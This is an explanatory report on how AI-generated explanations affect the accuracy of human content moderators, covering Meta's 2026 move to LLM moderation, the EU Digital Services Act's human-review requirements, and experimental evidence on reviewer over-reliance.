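# Designing AI explanations for human content reviewers

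## What content reviewers decide and what the AI shows them

Content moderation means deciding whether material that people put online may stay there, under the law and a platform's own rules. Software decides most cases, and people decide the rest, increasingly with an AI system's output on the screen beside the post. A reviewer is anyone who decides whether content breaks a rule, and a professional reviewer does this as a job. A recommendation is the AI's suggested decision on an item, such as "violates the hate speech rule". An explanation is anything else the screen shows to help the reviewer judge, with or instead of the recommendation, such as marked words, a passage of policy, reasons, evidence or a confidence score.

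A good explanation lets a reviewer see quickly whether the AI is right, while a bad one wastes time or makes a wrong recommendation look sound. Telling the two apart takes experiments, and the results depend a good deal on which cases reach the reviewer.

### From flag to appeal

Take a platform with this rule: posts may not compare people to animals because of where they come from, except when people joke about their own group. Under a photograph of a crowded seafront, somebody writes: "Here come the Norfield lot again. Like pigeons. One drops a chip and forty turn up." (Norfield is an invented town.)

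A small, fast model called a classifier scores the post first. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that running a large language model over every post is often too slow and too expensive. Platforms therefore tend to save the large model for ambiguous posts, which the small one misjudges because of sarcasm, cultural nuance or complicated harassment. The pigeon post is ambiguous because it has the form of a dehumanising comparison but the tone of a joke.

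If the system's confidence that a post does or does not violate policy is high enough, it acts without human review. Otherwise the post goes into a queue for professional reviewers, who may get through hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, and work from a long policy that keeps changing. Kath and colleagues write that language models can help at this stage by condensing long evidence, such as a video transcript or a comment thread, and by drafting an explanation of the decision in the terms of the policy. They expect this to make enforcement more consistent.

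The reviewer decides, the platform tells the author, and the author may appeal, which sends the post to a reviewer again. Hard cases can be reviewed several times. For example, automated systems at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as possible incitement. Two human reviewers then reached opposite decisions. Policy specialists found no violation, and in 2024 the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation, agreed with them. Anyone measuring whether an explanation makes reviewers more accurate has to say whose answer counts as correct in such cases.

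### One post, six displays

Suppose the AI recommends removing the pigeon post. Its designers could put any of the following next to it.

| Kind of explanation | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Generic explanation | "This rule covers posts that compare people to animals because of where they come from." | Everything about this particular post |
| Highlights | "Norfield lot" and "pigeons" in yellow | Why those words matter |
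| Structured explanation | "Norfield lot" with the tag *target: people from a place*; "like pigeons" with the tag *animal comparison* | Whether the tags are right, and whether an exception applies |
| Free-text explanation | "The post likens people from Norfield to pigeons, suggesting that they are greedy pests. This breaks the rule." | Whether to believe it |
| Confidence score | "Violation: 71%" | What the doubt is about |
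| Evidence-only display | An earlier comment by the same author, "Norfield born and bred", beside the text of the exception for jokes about one's own group | The decision itself |

The generic explanation would be the same for any post under the rule. Highlights mark words and leave the reasoning to the reviewer. A structured explanation also states the role each part plays under the rule, so a reviewer can check the rule's conditions one at a time. Free text does the most reasoning for the reviewer, but the two sentences about the pigeon post miss the exception, even though they are fluent and fit the words on the screen. The evidence-only display gives neither reasoning nor verdict. It settles the matter here, but the example is a favorable one, because the AI found the one comment that counted. If the AI had fetched three irrelevant comments, the reviewer would have had more to read and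 nothing that helped them decide.

Free text has another weakness, which comes from how developers train language models. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Meguellati in which models asked to explain toxic posts often cleaned up the language and so left out the cues that made the posts harmful. Careful prompting fixed this. Without it, a reviewer who reads the summary before the post, or instead of it, could judge a milder text than the one the user wrote.

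Most real screens would combine these displays. Designers can also use an evaluative display, which gives arguments for and against several decisions instead of a single recommendation.

### Reviewers who check AI outputs

Some reviewers judge text written by an AI. For example, when a chatbot tells a user how much paracetamol a child may take, a reviewer may have to decide whether the answer breaks the developer's rule on medical advice, or whether its claims are true. The job has the same parts as the pigeon case: an item, a rule, a second AI's recommendation and perhaps an explanation. The items are often longer, and the reviewer may be a crowd worker or a physician.

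Some of the best evidence on explanations comes from fact-checking AI answers, partly because researchers can look up many of the correct answers, such as the right dose of a drug. Abuse is harder to score. Kath and colleagues cite a 2022 dataset by Hartvigsen, made up mostly of implicitly toxic statements, on which human annotators agreed only moderately about harm, intent and stereotyping. Results from fact-checking therefore tend to be clearer than results from hate speech, and they may not carry over to posts where the difficulty is working out what the author meant.

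### The shift to AI review in 2026

Large platforms are now handing much of the reviewer's work to language models. Meta (2026), for example, announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI wherever it consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. Those vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Meta said people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

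By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of all review requests at Meta, and the company was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. The 13% is relative, so if reviewers were wrong on 10 items in 100, the models would be wrong on 8.7.

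Some of Meta's employees are less happy. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the same *Financial Times* reporting, cites one insider who said that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly hide them from other users, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. It also reports that layoffs had begun, mostly among contractors. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can beat people on average across many scam and solicitation posts and still do worse than they do on irony.

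The Oversight Board's leaders expect something like that. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, a response to the March plan, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and of sparing reviewers the worst material, but wrote that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta for regular audits and for publication of its test results. In October the Board began its own study, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board is drawing on early, confidential access to Meta's system, and asked the public how platforms should route cases, when to escalate them to people, and how appeals should work.

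Two of Meta's failures in the autumn are weaker evidence than they seem, because neither is a clear case of a language model misreading a post. Wallace reports that automatic translation turned a comment calling a Brazilian presidential candidate a "future prisoner" into one calling him "future president", and that Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes in the middle of its day of action. Meta attributed the suspension first to unusual rates of activity and then to a network security system. Meta's remedy in Brazil is more relevant to the reviewer's job. It promised the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

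### What is left for people

Automating the clear cases shortens the reviewers' queue, but the AI is wrong about a larger share of the posts that remain. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 flagged posts reach reviewers, 800 of them clear and 200 hard, and that the AI's recommendation is right on 98% of the clear posts and 75% of the hard ones. It is then wrong on 16 clear posts and 50 hard ones, or about one post in fifteen overall. If the platform starts closing the 800 clear posts automatically, reviewers see only the 200 hard ones, where the AI is wrong one time in four, even though the model hasn't changed. A reviewer who learned to trust the AI in the old queue will trust it too much in the new one. The 16 mistakes among the clear posts will come to light only if somebody appeals or an auditor samples them.

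For the same reason, an experiment in which the AI errs on one item in fifteen tests a different job from one in which it errs on one in four. The direction of the errors matters too. Kath and colleagues report a 2025 comparison by Zhang in which two instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too few posts as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, which had further training on human preferences, labelled too many. All four models are now old, but a reviewer whose AI flags too many posts spends the day clearing innocent ones, and needs reasons to disagree with the AI far more often than reasons to agree.

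It is less certain that the remaining work is also more upsetting. *Inside content moderation* (2025), an article from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, reports that people tend to be left with the hardest and most upsetting material, and that the big platforms often outsource this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. Meta, however, intends AI to take over at least some of the upsetting material, and lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to AI. If that works, reviewers would see less of the graphic material and more of the ambiguous cases.

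Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder. A reviewer who accepts a mistaken recommendation may therefore cause the next model to repeat the mistake.

### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online services, requires human involvement when platforms handle users' complaints about moderation decisions. Under Article 20, in the text from the Council of the European Union, online platforms other than most small firms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. Users may complain about a removal, reduced visibility, a suspended account, lost income from a post, or a refusal to act on somebody's report. The platform must answer with a reasoned decision. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise that decision, and the platform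 may not leave it entirely to software.

Article 20(6) covers the decision on the complaint. The original removal can be fully automatic, though Article 17 requires the platform to give the author a statement of reasons that includes, where applicable, information on how it used automation. Article 20(6) also does not specify what the supervising staff must see, or for how long.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) may not require a person to look at each complaint. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that supervision can mean oversight of the whole system. They cite Recital 58, part of the law's preamble, which applies the phrase "subject to human review" to complaint-handling systems rather than to individual complaints. The operative paragraph supports them less well, because it forbids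 platforms to fully automate "decisions". Their practical case is stronger. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and even the fraction that people appeal would be too much for any workforce to review. Reviewers under quotas also tend to defer to the software (a form of over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong), so more human checks could mean more rubber-stamping. Griffin and Stallman would rather have well-paid experts examine representative samples, with a proper human hearing for people who lose a whole account. They also want explanation to go both ways, with the reviewer learning what triggered the flag and the system learning from the reviewer what it failed to distinguish, such as news about terrorism from recruitment for it.

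Stenzel and Kettemann (2026), in *Better Together*, go further and argue that the Act fails to recognise how people and machines make moderation decisions together. They propose a code of conduct for that interaction.

*Factors That Matter*, a literature review by Mahlow (2026), identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement in automated decisions is meaningful. These factors are intended as a basis for judging both existing and planned systems. Mahlow finds that disciplines define and build the "human in the loop" in very different ways, and that researchers do not yet understand well enough what determines the quality of decisions made jointly by people and software. The aim is for people to improve the automated decisions and to help design and train the software as well as reviewing single cases.

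Mahlow is an associated researcher on HIIG's wider project *Human in the Loop?*, whose research director, Wolfgang Schulz, names some conditions of his own: the person's qualifications, their power to influence the machine's process, and the rules on liability. The project's study of bank lending shows how that power varies. Some loan officers can review an automated decision in full, some can only make changes to it, and some must keep to criteria fixed in advance. The design of a moderation screen also determines how much influence its users have. If the reviewer of the pigeon post can press "agree" or "disagree" but cannot open the thread, they have no practical way to apply the exception for people joking about their own town.

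## Setting the goal and choosing the measures

The goal of adding an explanation to a review screen is to help reviewers decide more posts correctly. Measuring accuracy takes effort, so designers often ask reviewers whether they like the explanation, or count how often they agree with the AI. Both measures can rise while decisions get worse. Agreement rises whenever an explanation persuades a reviewer to accept a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is correct. Reviewers may also like an explanation because it saves them from thinking a post through, which helps only if the explanation is sound.

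### What the users of two dashboards thought

Bunde (2021), in *AI-Assisted and Explainable Hate Speech Detection for Social Media Moderators*, presented a dashboard that explained why a model had classed a text as hateful. The explanations made people rate the dashboard as more useful, easier to use and more trustworthy, and keener to use it. A longer project on the same kind of dashboard, *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (2022), tested three versions on 11, 190 and 360 people. All had some experience of moderating social media, though most came from crowd-work sites. In the last experiment, half the people saw posts with the words that had most influenced the model's classification highlighted, and half saw the same screen without highlights. The people who saw highlights reported much less mental effort and found the dashboard more informative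 and trustworthy. The evaluation relied on ratings and did not measure how many posts people judged correctly.

That count would have been useful because many of the model's flags were wrong. The model classified 86% of 790 test posts correctly, but 79 of the 219 posts it flagged as hate speech were not hate speech. So the highlights increased people's trust in a system whose flags were wrong more than a third of the time. The highlights may also have helped people notice the wrong flags, but ratings don't measure that.

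Ratings are still useful. In response to the first-round interviews, the designers dropped a bar chart that people found superfluous and added a way to contact a post's author. Reviewers are also the best judges of how tiring or upsetting a screen is to work with, but they can't reliably judge their own accuracy, because a reviewer who has been misled by an explanation doesn't know it.

Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, found that ratings can give the wrong idea of how well an explanation works, and so can proxy tasks, which stand in for the real job (such as guessing what the AI will recommend). In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 crowd workers predicted strangers' incomes, reoffending and dating choices with advice from AI models that were each right 70% of the time. They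 found advice in a more human-like style more useful in some of the tasks, but on average they performed no better with it. Self-reported reliance is also an imprecise measure of how much people follow the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

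A second moderation dashboard shows the problem with counting agreement. For *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media* (2023), Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues asked 40 volunteers, 34 of them university students, to rate posts in English or German after seeing a suggested label. Some saw only the AI's label, and others saw it on a dashboard with highlighted words, a confidence gauge and similar posts. A third group saw labels from a person, and a fourth saw AI labels that a person had revised. For German posts, people agreed with 58.6% of the AI's labels when shown alone and 76% when shown on the dashboard. For English posts, they agreed with 64% and 68%, and agreement was highest for the revised labels, at 76%.

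The German result shows only that people agreed with the model more often, although Geleta and colleagues read it as evidence that explanations improve moderators' decisions. Their German model correctly classified 68% of test posts as hate or non-hate. If the study's posts were typical, people who agreed with 76% of the model's labels must have accepted at least 8 wrong labels in every 100 they saw. The study also spread 40 people over four kinds of label and two languages, so each percentage is based on very few people, and chance may explain a good part of the pattern.

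### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

A better measure starts by separating the posts the AI got right from those it got wrong. Let p be the share of posts on which the AI's recommendation is right. Let a₁ be reviewers' accuracy on those posts, and a₀ their accuracy on the posts where the AI is wrong. Their overall accuracy, A, is then:

A = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀

Explanations often make reviewers readier to follow the AI, which raises a₁ and lowers a₀. Call the rise in a₁ the gain and the fall in a₀ the loss. Subtracting the old A from the new one gives a change of p × gain − (1 − p) × loss, so the explanation pays only if:

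p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

In an invented example, reviewers who see only the AI's recommendation are right on 88% of posts where the AI is right and 64% of posts where it is wrong. When they also see an explanation, these figures change to 94% and 44%, a gain of 6 points and a loss of 20.

| | AI right on 80% of posts | AI right on 60% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' accuracy with the recommendation alone | 83.2% | 78.4% |
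| Reviewers' accuracy with the explanation added | 84.0% | 74.0% |
| Change | +0.8 points | −4.4 points |

The break-even value of p is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 20/26, or about 77%. A designer who tested this explanation on the whole queue, where the AI is right on 80% of posts, would see a small improvement and launch it. If the platform then automated the clear cases and left reviewers with posts on which the AI is right 60% of the time, the same explanation would produce a net loss of more than four points.

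The value of p can vary widely within one system. For the hate speech model in *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, it was 86% across all 790 test posts, 64% among the posts the model flagged, and 95% among those it cleared. The invented explanation would add about 2.5 points over the full set but subtract 3.4 on the flagged posts, which are the ones a moderator is most likely to see.

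These calculations assume that the gain and the loss are the same for every kind of post, which may not be true. Reviewers make more mistakes of their own on hard posts, so a good explanation can correct more there. Measuring a₁ and a₀ separately for clear and hard posts would show such differences. Data for estimating a₀ accumulate slowly when the AI is usually right, so tests often include seeded errors, which are items deliberately given a wrong recommendation or explanation.

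A recent experiment shows why it is useful to measure responses to correct and incorrect AI advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used a combined score for how often people followed correct advice and overrode incorrect advice. Adding explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The explanations probably made people somewhat more willing to follow any advice, which is an improvement only where most of the advice is right.

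Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes matter more to platforms than others. Leaving up a credible threat may do far more harm than removing a harmless joke. A platform can account for this by giving the worse mistake more weight, but it then has to split a₀ again, into posts the AI wrongly flagged and posts it wrongly cleared. The split is needed because an explanation that leads reviewers to remove acceptable posts does a different amount of harm from one that leads them to keep posts they should remove.

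The goal should also account for time. An explanation that takes three seconds to read adds 20 minutes to a day of 400 posts. That may be justified for appeals against account suspensions but not for spam. It is best to decide before the test how many extra seconds a point of accuracy is worth, because afterward designers will be tempted to pick whichever measure improved.

### Whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind

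The figures for a₁ and a₀ show how often reviewers end up right, but not how they reached their answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios to measure this. Both require the reviewer to answer without help, see the AI's advice, and then answer again.

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
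- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

A low score on relative AI reliance means that a person relies too little on the AI, and a low score on relative self-reliance means that they rely on it too much. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

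The ratios help explain why the loss in the invented example is much bigger than the gain. Suppose the reviewers are right 80% of the time on their own, whether or not the AI is right, and never abandon an answer that the AI confirms. Where the AI is right, it can correct only the 20% of posts they got wrong. If the explanation raises relative AI reliance from 40% to 70%, a₁ rises by 30% of that 20%, or 6 points. Where the AI is wrong, it can mislead them on the 80% they got right. If relative self-reliance falls from 80% to 55%, a₀ drops by 25% of that 80%, or 20 points. A persuasive explanation is therefore riskier for competent reviewers than for novices, because competent reviewers have fewer mistakes for the AI to fix and more correct answers for it to overturn.

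Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 crowd workers (199 after one exclusion), who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. With highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%. People who saw highlights gained 2.5 points of accuracy between their first and second answers, while those who saw only the verdict lost 1.6. Even so, the highlights group's final accuracy was 56.3% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

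The highlights made people more likely to take good advice, but a survey of trust would have missed this effect. On a seven-point scale, people rated their trust in the AI at 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them.

The ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that only marked the important features. But people who saw explanations with examples were less likely to keep a correct first answer than people who saw no explanation. Whether such a design is worth using depends again on p, and a single score for "appropriate reliance" would hide this trade-off.

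Most moderation logs store only the final decision, which makes both ratios impossible to calculate. When a reviewer agrees with the AI, the log doesn't show what they would have decided alone. If the recommendation was wrong, the AI may have changed a correct answer, or the reviewer may have made the same mistake without it. If the recommendation was correct, the reviewer may have learned something from the explanation or may not have needed it. A platform needs to know whether an explanation is misleading reviewers or they would be wrong without it, because the first problem requires changing the explanation and the second requires training or a clearer policy.

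One solution is to record reviewers' answers on a sample of posts before they see any AI output. This takes time and alters the job, because a reviewer who has committed to an answer reads the explanation differently. Another solution is to have a second group of reviewers judge the same posts without AI. Comparing the groups shows whether the AI does harm on balance, but not which decisions it changed.

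Even with first answers, the ratios ignore every post on which the reviewer and the AI initially agreed, including those where both were wrong. In the pigeon case, the reviewer might at first agree with the AI that the post should be removed, then see the author's earlier comment, "Norfield born and bred", and decide to keep it. Helping a reviewer correct a mistake they shared with the AI is the best thing an explanation could do, but neither ratio counts it. The plain figure for a₀ does, which is a reason to report it alongside the ratios.

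Schemmer and colleagues also point out a limit on what any explanation can achieve. If the AI's errors are random and undetectable, nobody can tell bad advice from good, so the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person and never follow it if it is less accurate. Explanations can improve on this policy only where the AI's mistakes follow a pattern a person can recognise, such as missing an exception to a rule.

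### How much explanations add on average

Several researchers have pooled experiments on people working with AI and expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, so there was no complementarity. The shortfall was slightly larger (an effect size of −0.27) for tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as content review does.

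The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both (+0.46), and when the AI was, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same interface for different tasks. People scored 81% at classifying photographs of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, reviewers will help most with the irony and local references that models misread, and may reduce accuracy on routine spam.

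In October 2026, the same team published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the figures, and they will keep updating the results. The new analysis covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one, but the pattern is much the same.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked specifically at explanations and covered 27 articles. An early meta-analysis on the same question, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), covered only nine articles and found a positive effect overall.

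| Meta-analysis | Material | Comparison | Effect (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments | Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| | | Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 papers | Person with AI against person alone | +0.53 |
| | | Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.35 |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 articles | AI with explanation against no help | +0.52 |
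| | | AI with explanation against AI without | +0.09 |

The last row matters most to someone designing an explanation. If reviewers' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from person to person, a g of 0.09 is an improvement of slightly less than one point. Even that estimate may be too high, because Haag found an effect of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, in the studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. When a paper compares an AI that gives explanations with no help at all and credits the explanations with the whole improvement, most of that improvement comes from the AI itself.

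The two analyses by Vaccaro's team gave different results on explanations. In the first, explanations made no significant difference. In the second, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself. But the second result comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways too. The team calls it exploratory. Haag's comparison suits the question better because it is between people who saw an explanation and people who saw the same kind of advice without one. However, it covers marked features, examples and altered versions of the input, so it provides little evidence about the free text that language models now write.

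An average near zero can also result from large effects that cancel out. The pooled studies report overall accuracy, so at p = 0.8, an explanation that added 6 points when the AI was right and took away 20 when it was wrong would look almost useless. Results from crowd workers also may not match those from professional content reviewers, because crowd workers in *AutoAnalysis* benefited less from AI than other participants did.

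The right baseline depends on what the platform would do otherwise. If it could lawfully close a class of posts automatically, reviewers using AI have to make better decisions than the AI alone to justify the expense of employing them. If the law or the platform's own policy requires a person to decide, the fair comparison is between the same reviewer's decisions with and without the explanation.

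### Whose answer counts as correct

All these measures depend on knowing which posts the AI got wrong. In moderation, that means comparing its recommendation with a policy label, the decision that the platform's policy experts consider correct. Experts can dispute such labels, just as two of Meta's reviewers disagreed over the speech in Pakistan's parliament. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that over-reliance is harder to detect where there is no clear benchmark for the right answer. A platform still has to decide what to do with each post, so measuring reviewers against its policy is reasonable. "Accuracy" then means consistency with that policy, which may be mistaken.

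Careless labels make a good explanation look less effective than it is. If 10% of labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, a true improvement of 4 points in accuracy will show up as 3.2, because some of the reviewers' correct decisions are counted as errors and some of their errors as correct. A large enough test can still detect the smaller improvement.

Labels that share the AI's mistakes are much more dangerous. The explanation in the earlier example gains 6 points when the AI is right and loses 20 when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong on 30 posts in 100, the true effect is a loss of 1.8 points. But if the labels repeat the AI's mistake on 10 of those 30 posts, every reviewer whom the explanation persuades to follow the AI on those 10 counts as having improved. The test then shows a gain of 2.2 points, and the platform would launch an explanation that makes its reviewers' decisions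 worse.

The labels and the model can easily share mistakes. Labels may come from past reviewers who saw a similar recommendation, and the model may have learned from those reviewers' decisions, as Meta's models do. The labellers may also have seen no more than the model did. If they judged the pigeon post without its thread, they would have marked it as a violation, and a reviewer who opened the thread and correctly applied the exception would lose a point.

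It helps to have several experts label each test post independently, with the full thread visible and the AI's output hidden. The posts they agree on can be used to measure a₁ and a₀. The disputed posts should be reported separately, because a majority vote would count a real disagreement about the policy as an error by any reviewer who sided with the minority. For those posts, it makes more sense to check whether the reviewer found the fact the dispute depends on and whether they passed the post to a specialist.

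## Choosing what to show: verdict, confidence, reasoning or evidence

An AI system that reviews an item may look up facts, reason about them, reach a verdict and estimate how likely that verdict is to be right. A designer can show reviewers all of this or only part of it. The most detailed comparison of these options, from fact-checking, found that people judged hard items best when they saw the AI's evidence without its reasoning or verdict. This advantage disappeared once they had more practice.

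### Ten displays of one AI's work

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, report a series of experiments at Google DeepMind. Crowd workers judged whether individual sentences were accurate, and could search the web. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, had given real users in late 2023 or early 2024. The researchers had screened the workers for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each of the 1,918 sentences, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer.

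The AI assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. For a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, it found one quotation that gave an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another that gave the content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. It compared the two, and the verdict was "accurate", with 95% confidence. The researchers calculated the confidence score by running the model 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

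Across all the sentences, participants without help were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But the AI's confidence score predicted its errors well. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among participants was right 71.3% of the time. Once a platform has automated the clear cases, its human reviewers are left with content much like those 280 sentences.

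The researchers then split participants into ten groups of about 72 people and gave each group a different display. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw an evidence-only display of the search results plus the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of evidence with reasoning, verdict and confidence. The tenth saw a "debate" made up of two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

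| What people saw | Accuracy on the 280 hard sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations (evidence only) | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

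The paper's appendix puts accuracy without help at 67.3%, but one chart caption gives 69.3%. Only the lower figure fits the rest of the data. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, and people working without help scored 71.3% on those and 61.5% on the others, which averages to 67.4% (0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5). Evidence therefore added 6 points of accuracy, not 4. The "about 45%" was calculated the same way from the other two figures in its row. It agrees with the paper's statistical tests, which found clear over-reliance with that display.

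The evidence-only display was the only one that significantly improved overall accuracy. In the previous section's terms, it raised a₁ by 8 points and left a₀ roughly unchanged. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised a₁ by almost 15 points but lowered a₀ by about 16. The display that also included the confidence score had the same problem, with 84% accuracy when the AI was right and significant over-reliance when it was wrong.

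The confidence score did not make people more cautious, even though it was never above 62% on these sentences. When the AI was wrong, a verdict with a confidence score significantly reduced accuracy, but a verdict alone did not.

People were about as accurate with the debate or the plain search results as they were without help, and Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored both. This was a weak test of debate, because the debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. An evaluative display did better in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), where it helped people reporting illegal content make better decisions when the AI was wrong.

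The case for showing evidence alone is tentative. If evidence made no difference, a gain as large as 6 points would still occur by chance about 2 times in 100. But the researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline, and if none of them helped, the chance that at least one would do this well is closer to one in five. People were also not significantly more accurate overall with evidence alone than with the display of evidence, reasoning and verdict. We can be much more confident that the fuller display reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong, because chance would produce a drop that large less than once in a thousand tries.

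### When a verdict is worth showing

A designer choosing between the evidence-only display and the fuller one needs to know how often the AI will be right. In the table above, adding the reasoning and verdict gains about 7 points when the AI is right and loses 19 when it is wrong. By the break-even formula, the fuller display gives better results only if the AI is right on more than about 74% of items.

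An older experiment had a similar result. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to check claims that other people had written to be misleading. Some saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and others saw a short explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. When ChatGPT was right, people were 87% accurate with the explanation and 79% with the passages. When it was wrong, they were 35% accurate with the explanation, 54% with the passages and 49% with no help. At these rates, the two displays would produce equal accuracy if ChatGPT were right on about 70% of the claims. It was right on 78%, so overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages.

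Si and colleagues had only 16 people in each group, so the closeness of 70% and 74% may be partly luck. Both figures also assume that the gains and losses stay the same on easier items. Still, they suggest leaving out the verdict, as a rough rule, where the AI is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Newer models are right far more often than either of these, but if a platform sends reviewers only the posts its model is unsure about, the model's error rate on those posts can easily be that high.

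The explanation's one large advantage was speed. People took 1.0 minutes per claim with it and 2.5 minutes with the passages. In the DeepMind experiments, people were slower with every display than with no help, and slowest with raw search results. A reviewer with seconds per post cannot read ten passages, so an evidence-only display for moderation would have to be very selective.

Where the AI is usually right, the choice of display may matter less than whether to involve a person at all. When DeepMind's AI was confident about a sentence, it was more accurate than people with any kind of help. A platform would do better to automate such cases if it is free to. If the law requires human supervision, showing the verdict will probably raise accuracy, but mostly by getting people to agree with the AI, which is a poor reason to involve them.

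### Practice and the combined system

Jain and colleagues also measured the accuracy of a system that used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and people's majority vote on the other 280 sentences. The system was right 89.3% of the time when people had no assistance and 91.3% when they saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. People handled only one sentence in seven, so even a large improvement in their accuracy could raise overall accuracy by only a few points.

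These figures probably overstate the system's performance a little, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used to measure the result. The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% also overstates what evidence contributed. To collect enough ratings for a majority vote with evidence, the researchers let previous participants take part again, and the majority vote on the hard sentences rose from 71.3% to 84.5%. That 13-point rise is more than twice the 6 points that evidence added for individuals in the ten-group comparison. The researchers acknowledge that practice could account for a good part of it.

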